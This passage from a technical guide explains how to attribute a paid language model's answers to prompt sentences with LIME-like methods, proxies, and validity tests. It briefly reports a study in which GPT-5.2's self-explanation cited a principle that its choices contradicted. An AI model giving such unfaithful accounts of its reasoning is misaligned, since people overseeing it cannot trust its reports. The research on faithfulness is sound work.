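A user with a fixed number of calls can send many masks once each or fewer masks several times each. Both options average out noise in the scores, but using more masks also reduces another kind of error.

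In the shop's example, the answer variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The misfit variance, which comes from interactions, is 0.25², or about 0.06, for the prompt with two copies of the refund rule. Every answer to the same mask has the same misfit, so averaging r answers leaves a variance of

misfit variance + answer variance / r

With n half-and-half masks, the variance of a feature's weight is about 4/n times this. Multiplying the top and bottom by r gives

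variance of a weight ≈ 4(r × misfit variance + answer variance) / (n × r)

The budget fixes the denominator, which is the total number of calls. A larger r therefore increases the variance unless the misfit is zero. Even with zero misfit, repeats do slightly worse, because the regression uses d + 1 masks to fit its weights and baseline. The table gives the standard error of a weight for 400 calls, corrected for those d + 1 masks.

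| Division of 400 calls | Effects add up | Two copies of the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| 400 masks, one answer each | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| 200 masks, two answers each | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 100 masks, four answers each | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| 40 masks, ten answers each | 0.029 | 0.118 |

With ten answers per mask, the map of the second prompt is more than three times as noisy as it would be with 400 different masks, even though each averaged score looks precise.

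Repeats can be worthwhile when they cost less than new masks. Suppose each new mask has a one-off cost of a, and every answer to it costs b. The variance for a given budget is then lowest when

r = √((answer variance × a) / (misfit variance × b))

Caching creates this situation for long prompts, because repeated answers share the whole input. If half-and-half masks leave 4,000 tokens of a contract, storing those tokens in the cache costs $0.04 on Fable 5.2 and reading them again costs $0.0008. With a 100-token reply, a is $0.0392 and b is $0.0048. For an answer variance of 0.04 and a misfit variance of 0.01, the formula gives about six answers per mask. At the same total cost, the variance of the weights is about 37% lower than with one uncached answer per mask, as long as enough masks remain to separate the features.

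The duplicated rule has a larger misfit, so the formula gives about two answers per mask. But two cached answers per mask do about 9% worse than one uncached answer at the same cost, because storing the text carries a 25% surcharge. There is even less reason to repeat masks with the shop's own short prompt, since most of its cost is output, which caching does not reduce.

Some repeats are still useful for measuring the answer variance. The shop could choose 20 of its masks at random and send each a second time, at a cost of about $0.12. Half the average squared difference within the pairs estimates the answer variance, and subtracting it from the surrogate's error variance estimates the misfit. For the duplicated rule, this would give roughly 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. A misfit this large would be a sign that the sentences interact, which more perturbations cannot fix.

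Suppose the shop has $3 to explain one prompt on Fable 5.2 and uses half-price batches. Measuring the noise with 20 answers to the full prompt costs $0.08. The rest buys about 950 masks with one answer each, which gives a standard error of about 0.013. If the model also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens every time, the 20 answers cost $0.48 and the rest buys 109 masks. The standard error rises to 0.043, which is small enough to detect the effect of the remark about the parcel (0.15) but not that of the instruction to keep to the policy (0.06).

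### Explaining a cheaper model instead

A cheap model can save much more if it responds to missing text as the expensive one does. Focus-LIME uses a proxy model only to narrow the text, whereas Liu and colleagues use the proxy's explanation as the final result. They justify this with research showing that different language models often behave alike on similar inputs. Because this doesn't hold for every prompt, they added two screening steps.

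Before using a proxy for a task, they test whether its explanations are good enough on average:

1. Take an input on which the two models give the same answer.
2. Explain it once with the proxy and once with the target model.
3. Measure how well each explanation predicts the target model's answers to perturbed inputs.
4. Subtract 90% of the target explanation's score from the proxy explanation's score.
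5. Repeat with more inputs until a 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely above or below zero, up to a maximum of 50 inputs.

The proxy passes if the interval lies above zero, and fails if the interval lies below zero or the test reaches its limit without a decision. As with S-LIME, testing again after each new input makes the proxy more likely to pass by chance than the stated confidence level implies.

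The other step checks, for each new prompt, whether the proxy and the target model give the same answer to the unaltered prompt. If they don't, the method discards the proxy's explanation and generates a new one using paid queries to the target model.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models. The five proxies, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, could run on a single consumer graphics card. The seven targets included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 70B. The models judged the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST), answered multiple-choice questions in five school subjects (MMLU), and wrote short answers to factual questions (Natural Questions). Every explanation used 1,000 perturbations and was produced with either LIME or Kernel SHAP, a related regression whose weights approximate Shapley values.

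The table shows how many times cheaper LIME explanations of GPT-4o became, after counting the cost of screening and of explanations that fell back on GPT-4o.

| Task | Inputs | Average paid proxy that passed | Best paid proxy | Best proxy run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2,210 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| MMLU | 1,321 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Short answers | 200 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 25.3 |

The headline saving of 90.5% matches the average for proxies run locally, which counts local computation as free. The best of the paid proxies saved about 87%. Savings were smaller when the target model was cheaper. For GPT-4o mini, the best paid proxy cut the cost of LIME to about a third on both sentiment and MMLU.

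Screening probably explains part of the weaker result on MMLU. Subjects average about 264 questions, so explaining 50 of them with GPT-4o would use 19% of the full cost. By the same arithmetic, the figure of 25.3 for short answers is hard to interpret, because it allows only about eight GPT-4o explanations among 200 questions, including those for screening and for every disagreement. A small model is unlikely to give the same written answer as GPT-4o to some 96% of factual questions, so the rule for agreement must have been looser than the identical outputs that the method's definition requires.

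The task-level test was reliable. With LIME, 100% of the proxies that passed on sentiment actually met the 90% standard, as did 99.4% on MMLU and 94.1% on short answers. With Kernel SHAP, all the proxies that passed met the standard on all three tasks. The test was also cautious, and with LIME it rejected 20% to 24% of suitable proxies.

The shop would gain nothing from this screening if it had only one refusal to explain, because the test can require target explanations for 50 prompts, which would cost about $307 on Fable 5.2 at 1,000 perturbations each. If the shop needed those explanations anyway, the screening would add almost nothing to the bill, and the shop would start saving with the next prompt.

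### What agreement on labels can hide

The screening depends on the fidelity score, which Liu and colleagues calculate as accuracy. For sentiment, this is how often an explanation's linear surrogate predicts the label that the target model gives to a perturbed sentence. Qwen 2.5 7B's explanations predicted GPT-4o's sentiment labels 89.6% of the time, and GPT-4o's own explanations did so 91.7% of the time. On MMLU, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%.

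Such scores can be high even when the weights are wrong. If the shop's assistant still refuses in 90% of perturbations, a surrogate that always predicts a refusal has an accuracy of 90%, even though it gives every sentence a weight of zero. A proxy's map could therefore highlight the wrong sentences and still score well. A stricter test would compare the two models' weights directly, or delete the proxy's top sentences from the target's prompt.

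Checking that the models agree on the unaltered input matters. On high-school chemistry questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's explanations predicted GPT-4o's choices 58.6% of the time. Keeping only the questions on which the models agreed raised this to 73.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models diverge more on questions that need precise calculation, and they expect proxies to work less well for tasks that require complex reasoning.

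That seriously limits current use, because all their targets are older models that answered without reasoning at length. A map from a small proxy may be of little use for explaining a leading model that works through a contract for thousands of tokens before answering. Their experiments on sentiment and MMLU also used the probabilities of the first output token, which some of the newest models do not return.

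Their practical tests are better evidence that proxy explanations identify useful parts of a prompt. In one, the aim was to delete as many worked examples from the prompts as possible while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Kernel SHAP weights determined which examples to delete first. The table gives the average share of examples deleted over eight tasks.

| Method for choosing examples | Average share deleted |
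|---|---|
| Random | 45.9% |
| LLMLingua, a prompt-compression method | 50.3% |
| AttnComp, a method based on attention | 50.6% |
| Explanations from the proxy | 55.4% |
| Explanations from GPT-4o | 60.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that the proxy achieved 91.3% of GPT-4o's result. Random deletion achieved about 75% by the same measure, because many of the examples were unnecessary. It is fairer to compare improvements over random deletion, and the proxy's improvement was about two-thirds of that from GPT-4o's explanations.

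The proxy came closer to matching GPT-4o in a test with misleading examples. Liu and colleagues added these to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative weight. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy rose to 90.7% using the proxy's weights and 91.5% using GPT-4o's. With random deletion, it was 79.6%.

### RoPE-LIME: one call to the paid model

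*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) makes only one paid call, in which the closed model answers the original prompt. A smaller open model then computes the likelihood of that same answer given each altered prompt. A weighted linear regression on the changes in likelihood gives each feature its weight.

For the shop, the paid part would cost less than a cent on Fable 5.2. The scores would have no sampling noise, and the method would work even if the API returned only text. Like gSMILE, which it builds on, the method uses distances between texts for its closeness weights, but it calculates them from the open model's internal representation of each token. This representation encodes the tokens' relative positions, which is meant to keep the distance steady when removing a sentence shifts the text after it.

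The regression predicts how much the answer's likelihood changed, but the method reports the absolute size of each weight as a share of the total. The map therefore does not show direction, and a sentence that favoured approval could look the same as one that favoured refusal.

Picov and Goru also propose Sparse-K sampling, which sets the number of perturbations to c × log K, where c and K depend on the feature count. In their best reported settings, c was either the feature count or half of it, so the number of perturbations grew faster than the number of features, although they describe the growth as logarithmic. With natural logarithms, the best setting for a prompt of eight sentences gives about 19 perturbations, more than twice as many as leave-one-out.

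The parameter K is also supposed to be the number of features that each perturbation keeps active. One of the winning settings makes K four times the square root of the feature count. For a prompt with eight sentences, that is about 11, which is more than the number of features available. Either the software caps K, or K affects only the number of perturbations.

RoPE-LIME did better than the methods it was compared with, but its results were still modest. Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words by hand in each of 50 short MMLU questions and allowed 60 perturbations per question. The ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking, was 0.56 for RoPE-LIME with an open 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.43 for gSMILE with GPT-4o mini.

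On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the researchers checked whether the weights ranked the annotated supporting sentences first. For prompts with six to eight sentences, Sparse-K scored 0.64 and leave-one-out scored 0.45. Part of that lead may come from selection, because they chose the best of many Sparse-K settings for each prompt length on the same examples they used for scoring.

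### Whose behaviour the map describes

Neither experiment tested whether RoPE-LIME's top features influenced the closed model. The open model's map partly matched the words and sentences that people had marked as important, but GPT-4o mini could have relied on something else.

The calculation depends only on the prompt, the text of the answer and the open model. If two paid assistants wrote identical refusals, one because of the 30-day rule and the other because of its instructions, RoPE-LIME would give both the same map. That map shows which sentences make the refusal likely according to the open model. In the shop's case, the refund rule would probably rank high because the refusal repeats the words "30-day", just as string matching did well on likelihood in the WikiBio test.

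Such a map can still suggest what to check. If it highlights the refund rule, the shop can delete the rule and ask the paid assistant for a few new answers. These cost only a few cents and are evidence about the assistant itself.

### AttriBoT: savings for a fixed answer

AttriBoT also scores a fixed answer, but the evidence for its proxies is more direct. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel compared the leave-one-out effects of small models with those of the large model being approximated. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation was 0.94 with an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter one. This is stronger evidence than agreement on labels, because a map with every weight at zero could not produce such a correlation.

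They combined proxies with three other ways to save computation.

- **Reusing earlier calculations.** Leave-one-out changes only one place in the prompt, so on average about half of the text comes before the change and needs no new processing. In theory this doubles the speed, and in practice the gain was about 1.6 times.
- **Removing paragraphs first.** The effect of removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects. The method keeps only the strongest paragraphs and then tests their sentences in the shortened text. With ten paragraphs of five sentences, of which it keeps two, the work falls from about 50 full-length runs to the equivalent of 12.
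- **Narrowing with a proxy.** A small model discards most of the text and the large one scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept its top ten passages, they included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and their results were still closer to the large model's exact leave-one-out effects than the results of earlier methods were. At that speed, explaining an answer takes about a thirtieth of the computation needed to write it.

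A customer of a paid API can use only some of this. Caching can reduce the bill for leave-one-out because leave-one-out, unlike random masking, keeps long openings of the text intact. One pass over an 8,000-token contract with 300 sentences would cost about $20 on Fable 5.2 without caching, or about $11 if the provider could reuse the text up to any sentence. Removing paragraphs first also works through an API, although noisy answers can make the method discard the wrong paragraph.

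The high correlations for proxies may not carry over to a paid model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used large and small models from the same families, with closely related designs and training, whereas the shop would have to compare Fable 5.2 with an unrelated open model or a cheaper paid one. To measure how well the two sets of weights agree on one prompt, the shop must pay for a reliable map from the expensive model, and it then no longer needs the proxy for that prompt. A proxy therefore saves money only when the shop has many similar prompts and tests the agreement on a sample of them.

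## How to test whether an explanation can be trusted

An explanation built from the paid model's own answers can also be wrong while looking much like a correct one. The table lists five tests the shop can apply, roughly in order of cost. It assumes that the shop has fitted a least-squares surrogate to 100 masks, in which each sentence had a 50% chance of being removed.

| Test | What the shop compares | Extra calls |
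|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Weights from two sets of masks | 0 to 100 |
| Held-out masks | Predicted and actual scores for masks outside the fit | 0 to 30 |
| Deletion | Scores without the strongest sentences and without random ones | 20 |
| Sufficiency | Scores with only the strongest sentences and with only random ones | 20 |
| Planted sentences | Estimated and known effects of added sentences | About 120 |

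### Rerun with new masks

A full rerun with new masks doubles the bill. The shop can avoid this by splitting its 100 answers at random into two halves and fitting a surrogate to each. Each half has less data, so the two maps disagree more than two full maps would. Half the difference between a sentence's two weights is therefore a better guide to the error in the full map. For the shop, this half-difference is typically about 0.053, slightly above the true standard error of 0.045.

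A large difference between the two halves is a reason to distrust the map. A small difference shows only that there is little sampling noise, because both halves use the same score, the same way of removing text and the same linear surrogate, and so share any mistakes these cause.

### Predict answers outside the fit

For a held-out check, the shop sets some masks aside, fits the surrogate to the rest, and predicts the scores of the masks it set aside. The usual measure is

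R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is an actual score, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the held-out scores. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A value of 0 means that the surrogate did no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative value means that it did worse.

Suppose the surrogate has a baseline of 0.20 and weights of 0.38 for the refund rule, 0.18 for the remark about the parcel and 0.04 for the instruction to keep to the policy. To keep the arithmetic short, all its other weights are zero. The shop sends six new masks:

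| Influential sentences kept | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Rule and remark | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Rule and instruction | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Remark and instruction | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Remark | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The squared errors add up to 0.126. The actual scores average 0.55, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.370. R² is therefore 1 − 0.126/0.370, or 0.66.

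Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. For each mask, they add up the weights of the sentences it keeps, then compare the order of these sums with the order of the actual scores. In the example, every mask is one place away from its predicted rank, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 6/(6 × 35), or 0.83.

The rank correlation ignores the size of the weights. If a penalty halved all three weights and the baseline rose to 0.365 to compensate, the predictions would keep the same order and the correlation would still be 0.83, but R² would fall to 0.51. The shop should therefore use R² if it wants to know how much a sentence matters, and the rank correlation if it only needs the order.

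Noise limits both measures. With half-and-half masks, the three sentences produce a variance of about 0.047 in the scores and the noise adds 0.04, so even a surrogate with exactly the right weights would have an R² of only about 0.54. A surrogate fitted to 100 masks would have an average R² of about 0.41 on new masks, but about 0.63 on the masks used to fit it, because it has partly fitted their noise. Six held-out masks are far too few for a reliable check, and even with 30, R² is typically off by about 0.14.

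The shop can use cross-validation to run this check without extra calls. It divides the answers it already has into five groups, predicts each group with a surrogate fitted to the other four, and pools the errors.

A good R² is little evidence that the weights of sentences with small effects are right. A surrogate with the right weight for the refund rule and zero for everything else would reach an R² of 0.46, close to the limit of 0.54, so the check cannot confirm the weights of the remark and the instruction.

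A surrogate can also fit well because it captures how the model responds to prompts that are missing essential text. Suppose one sentence contains the customer's request, and whenever that sentence is missing, the assistant asks how it can help and the score is 0.1. With the request present, the score is 0.8 if the prompt contains the refund rule and 0.6 if it does not. A linear surrogate fitted to masks that randomly keep each sentence half the time gives the request a weight of 0.6 and the rule a weight of 0.1, with an R² of 0.97. But removing the rule while keeping the request lowers the score by 0.2, twice the rule's weight. Calculating R² only on masks that keep the request would reveal the poorer fit.

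### Delete the strongest sentences

In a deletion test, the shop removes the k sentences with the largest weights and measures

drop = average score of the full prompt − average score without those k sentences

The shop needs new answers for this test, because it used the old ones to choose the sentences.

The test also needs a control, since removing any three sentences might change an answer. The control removes three random sentences instead, preferably of similar total length. In the shop's example, removing the right three sentences lowers the score by 0.61, compared with about 0.09 for three random ones. With ten answers of each kind, the difference of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.10, so 20 calls are enough to detect it. Liu and colleagues had no such control when they tested Focus-LIME on contracts.

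A map can pass this test even if only one of its three sentences matters, because the refund rule alone accounts for 0.40. Testing the instruction by itself would take about 180 calls for its effect of 0.06 to reach two standard errors. The test also doesn't measure the effect of sentences that the map left out.

Sometimes the score stays the same because the model didn't need the text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models may still predict a sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses one. If the shop's assistant refuses late refunds even without a written rule, the refund rule should have a weight near zero, and a map that gives it a large weight rightly fails the test.

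### Keep only the strongest sentences

The opposite test keeps the most influential sentences and removes the rest. The shop would also keep the customer's request so that the assistant has something to answer. If the full prompt averages 0.80 and the sentences' effects are additive, keeping the three influential sentences should produce a score of about 0.80, compared with about 0.28 for three random ones.

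Rezaee and colleagues call this sufficiency, and the deletion test corresponds to what they call comprehensiveness. They measure how much of the original output remains. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how far the model's prediction falls, so in its results a good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

The gap between the two tests tends to be negative for a small random selection of sentences. Rezaee and colleagues tested such selections with their entailment measure and found gaps of −0.244 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.283 for Gemma 2 9B. This makes sense, because a few random sentences are usually not enough to reproduce an output, and removing them usually does little harm. The gap of 0.131 for text-only LIME on Llama is therefore further above chance than a comparison with zero suggests. A fair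 random control must keep the same number of sentences as the map.

The sufficiency test's main weakness is that it removes most of the prompt. A low score can mean that the map failed to highlight an important part of the prompt, or that the remaining text was too fragmented for the assistant to interpret.

### Plant sentences with known effects

The shop can make a new map after adding two sentences to its prompt, one that should have no effect, such as "Our warehouse has a green door," and one that should have a known effect, such as "End every reply with the words 'Thank you for shopping with us.'"

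The shop can use the closing line to check the explanation, scoring each answer 1 if it contains those words and 0 if it does not. If the assistant follows the instruction whenever it is present, the planted sentence should have a weight near 1 and every other sentence a weight near 0. Any other result suggests a fault in the software, such as masks that do not line up with the sentences.

The shop can then return to its usual similarity score. It can measure the effect of the closing-line instruction with twenty direct calls, ten using the complete prompt and ten using the prompt without that instruction. The instruction's weight in the map should be similar to the measured effect, and the weight of the green-door sentence should be within about two standard errors of zero. Several irrelevant sentences would be better than one, because the spread of their weights shows how large a weight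 can be by chance.

Finding a planted sentence with a strong effect, like the malicious instructions that ContextCite found, does not show that a method would find an effect of 0.06. To test for weak effects, the shop needs a planted sentence with a weak effect and enough masks to detect it. Planted sentences can also change how the assistant uses the rest of the prompt, so this test is best for checking the procedure once, before the shop relies on it for many maps.

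### Two sentences, either of which is enough

A reader can still misread a map that passes some of these tests. In the prompt with two copies of the refund rule, removing one part at a time gives each copy a weight of zero, while removing parts at random gives each 0.5.

The second figure is a difference between average scores, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Prompts with A always score 1, and prompts without it average 0.5, because B is present in half of them. The full surrogate for random removal is

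predicted score = 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B

where A and B are 1 if the copy is present and 0 if it is not. It predicts 1.25 for the full prompt, which is an impossible score, and 0.75 when one copy is missing, although the assistant still refuses.

Suppose a second prompt splits the rule into two sentences: "Refunds end after a fixed period" and "The period is 30 days." The assistant refuses only if both are present. In a third prompt, two unrelated sentences each add 0.5 to the score.

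| How the sentences work | Score without A | Score without both | One-at-a-time weights | Random-removal weights | R² with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Effects add up | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Random removal produces the same map for all three prompts. The map is stable with enough masks, and it passes the deletion test for each prompt because removing both sentences always lowers the score by 1. Removing one sentence at a time produces an equally stable map, but for the first prompt it suggests that neither copy matters. The shop can distinguish the three cases by deleting A alone.

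To measure the interaction directly, the shop can compare all four combinations:

interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

The interaction between the two sentences is −1 when either one alone is enough, 1 when both are needed, and 0 when their effects add up. With five answers for each of the four combinations, the test takes 20 calls. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.18.

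If the shop doesn't know which pair to test, it can search its existing answers for free by checking whether the surrogate's errors depend on both sentences in a pair being present. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs. With 100 masks, each estimated interaction has a standard error of about 0.09, and noise alone would make the largest of the 190 estimates about 0.29. An interaction of 1 would be easy to detect, but one of 0.2 would be indistinguishable from noise.

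### A map that looks right

People often judge a map by its plausibility, meaning whether it highlights what they would have highlighted. This could easily mislead the shop, because a map that highlights the 30-day rule looks convincing even if the assistant refused because of the instruction to keep to the written policy.

A correct map can also look wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between text that supports a statement and text that caused the model to write it. If the assistant misreads a 60-day limit as 30 days and refuses the customer's request, a good map should highlight the rule, because it caused the refusal even though it supports the customer.

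Comparisons with human annotations have the same problem. Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier's reasons are more likely to match a person's on those texts, so the test is least informative about the errors that a user might most want to understand. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.46 to 0.84 across the three datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that several explanations can be valid for a subjective task, so a single human answer is a poor standard.

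### Are altered prompts too unlike real ones?

All five tests depend on the model's answers to altered prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for language models. Their objections concern explanations that models give of themselves, but also apply to LIME. A model can rely on its own knowledge, give different answers to the same prompt, and react to trivial changes such as a missing comma. It can also refuse to answer when the text is unnatural. When ChatGPT did this, Huang and colleagues told it to make its best guess, which also changed the prompt.

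Repeated answers account for random variation, and the shop can separately measure how much the model reacts to trivial changes. It could send ten versions of the prompt with different spacing or punctuation and compare their scores with those of ten identical prompts. If cosmetic changes lower the score by 0.05, an apparent effect of 0.06 from a whole sentence is weak evidence that the sentence matters.

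Whether an altered prompt is realistic depends on what the shop wants to know. If it is considering dropping one policy sentence, the assistant would receive the prompt without that sentence, not a prompt with ten sentences missing. Random masks are an efficient way to find sentences that may matter, but the shop should confirm an important one by deleting only that sentence from the full prompt. Infilling can make heavily altered prompts more natural, but the weights then depend on the replacement text.

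### Why explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

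Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For text, they used a small neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, and they compared the 11 strongest words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. That measure is strict, because one extra word near the top moves all the words below it. Two random rankings of 44 words, about the length of an average sentence, would match in about 2% of positions. Rank correlations over all the words showed more agreement, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods.

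The disagreement between explanation methods is unlikely to come mainly from too few samples, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended. On images divided into segments, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, so the amount of disagreement also depends on the data and the features.

In a separate survey, data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

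Two methods can disagree and both be correct because they measure different effects. For the duplicated refund rule, the weight of 0 is the effect of deleting one copy from the full prompt, and the weight of 0.5 is its average effect when other sentences may be missing. The shop should decide which effect it wants to know.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A customer of a paid API can't retrain the model, and agreement between two methods would not prove either right. When the methods disagree about certain sentences, deleting those sentences from the input and checking whether the output changes is a more useful next step.

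### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some explanation methods can be no better than guessing at questions such as whether increasing a feature raises the output. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of reference inputs.
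- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the weight it would have on its own.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any method with both properties, a flexible enough set of models contains two that behave differently near the input but for which the method gives the feature the same weight. A user who sees only the weight cannot tell the two models apart. In the worst case, the chance of correctly detecting a behaviour is no higher than the chance of a false alarm, so the user does no better than random guessing.

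This theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's weights are not complete. Suppose the shop's prompt has three copies of the refund rule, and any one of them is enough. If the masks remove each copy half the time, each copy gets a weight of 0.25, because it matters only when the other two are missing. The weights add up to 0.75, although removing all three copies lowers the score by 1. SHAP would give each copy one third.

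The theorem also assumes features that vary continuously, such as a person's income. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but each feature in a mask has only two, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply even to SHAP on the shop's masks. The shop can still run into the same kind of problem, because LIME and SHAP both give the two sentences weights of 0.5 each whether either one is enough or both are needed. The shop therefore can't tell from the weights alone what would happen if it deleted one.

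Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to chance on the images. They ran LIME with 100 samples per explanation and treated every pixel as a feature, and even the smallest images have 784 pixels. LIME's poor results on images may therefore be partly due to too few samples per feature.

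They recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. This can take many queries when features are continuous. In one of their examples with ten features, about 20,000 queries guarantee a detection rate of over 90%. The shop's question, whether deleting the refund rule changes the answer, is much simpler and needs only two prompts and perhaps ten answers to each. A map is still useful for deciding which of the 20 sentences to test.

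### Asking the model to explain itself

The cheapest alternative is to ask the assistant which sentences led to its answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared this with LIME, using ChatGPT and 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT rated the importance of every word and gave its confidence that the review was positive. LIME used an average of 183 perturbations and took about 20 minutes per explanation.

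Neither ChatGPT's own explanations nor LIME's were clearly better. When ChatGPT gave its verdict before explaining it, deleting the words it had rated highest lowered its confidence by 0.27 on the comprehensiveness measure, the same as for LIME. The two explanations often differed on which words mattered. Asking for an explanation lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 92% to 88%, or to 85% when the explanation came first.

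The tests could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones very well. ChatGPT stated its confidence as a round number such as 0.8, and removing one word left that number unchanged for 54.5% of the words when the verdict came first and 82.6% when the explanation came first. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations were equally good.

In 2026, Rezaee and colleagues used their WikiBio test to compare two open models, asking each to score how important every fact was to its own output. The table shows the gap between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a higher value is better.

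| Model and measure | Text-only LIME | Model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, entailment | 0.131 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 9B, entailment | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, embedding similarity | 0.301 | −0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, embedding similarity | 0.298 | −0.065 |

Gemma's own explanations did better than LIME on entailment, the measure that Rezaee and colleagues trust most, even though LIME used up to 1,000 queries per prompt. LIME did better in the other three comparisons, but embedding similarity gives higher scores to explanations that preserve the original wording. A model does not always have an advantage in explaining itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash explained Llama's outputs better than Llama did, with an entailment gap of 0.120.

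Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more support for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes/no judgements and moral dilemmas. One task was to decide whether a patient had heart disease. A second model saw the answer and had to predict what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. They measured

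gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

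But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Their study did not include LIME, and its short, structured cases are unlike a long prompt with a written answer.

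*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses a version of LIME to compare the features that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation of that answer. A mismatch suggests that the explanation was not based on the same evidence as the answer.

The shop can use self-explanations to get ideas cheaply. It should ask for one after the assistant has replied, so that the request cannot affect the decision. If the self-explanation attributes the reply to the refund rule, the shop can delete the rule and collect ten new answers, just as it would after seeing a map.

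### A plan for 200 calls

With 200 calls, the shop could use 110 to fit the surrogate, 20 to measure the noise and 70 to check the result. It should use only the 110 answers from the fit to choose the strongest sentences.

| Calls | Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Unaltered | Measure the noise and the average score |
| 110 | Half-and-half masks | Fit the surrogate |
| 30 | New half-and-half masks | Calculate R² on held-out answers |
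| 10 | Strongest sentences removed | Run the deletion test |
| 10 | Same number of random sentences removed | Provide a control |
| 10 | Only the single strongest sentence removed | Look for interactions |
| 10 | Only the strongest sentences and the request kept | Test sufficiency |

With 110 masks, each weight has a standard error of about 0.042. The shop should count a sentence as strong if its weight is above about 0.10, or 2.4 standard errors. The refund rule will almost always meet this threshold, the remark about the parcel usually will, and the instruction usually won't.

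Three results should lead the shop to discard the map:

- **The scores hardly vary.** If they vary no more across the masks than across the 20 unaltered prompts, the regression has nothing to explain. The shop may need a finer score or masks that remove more text.
- **The held-out R² is zero or negative.** In the shop's example it should be about 0.43, give or take 0.14.
- **The deletion test fails.** Removing the strongest sentences should lower the score by at least 0.20 more than removing random ones. That is about two standard errors, so a list of irrelevant sentences would pass only about 2% of the time.

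If removing only the strongest sentence lowers the score by much less or much more than its weight, that sentence probably interacts with another. A difference of more than about 0.17 is unlikely to be chance. The map may still identify the right sentences, but the weight does not predict the effect of deleting one alone. If the strongest sentences alone do not reproduce the refusal, the shop should add the next few and test again before treating the list as complete.

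These figures depend on how many sentences the masks remove. If the shop removes 20% of the sentences instead of half, the prompts are more natural, but the standard error rises to about 0.053 and the expected held-out R² falls to about 0.29.

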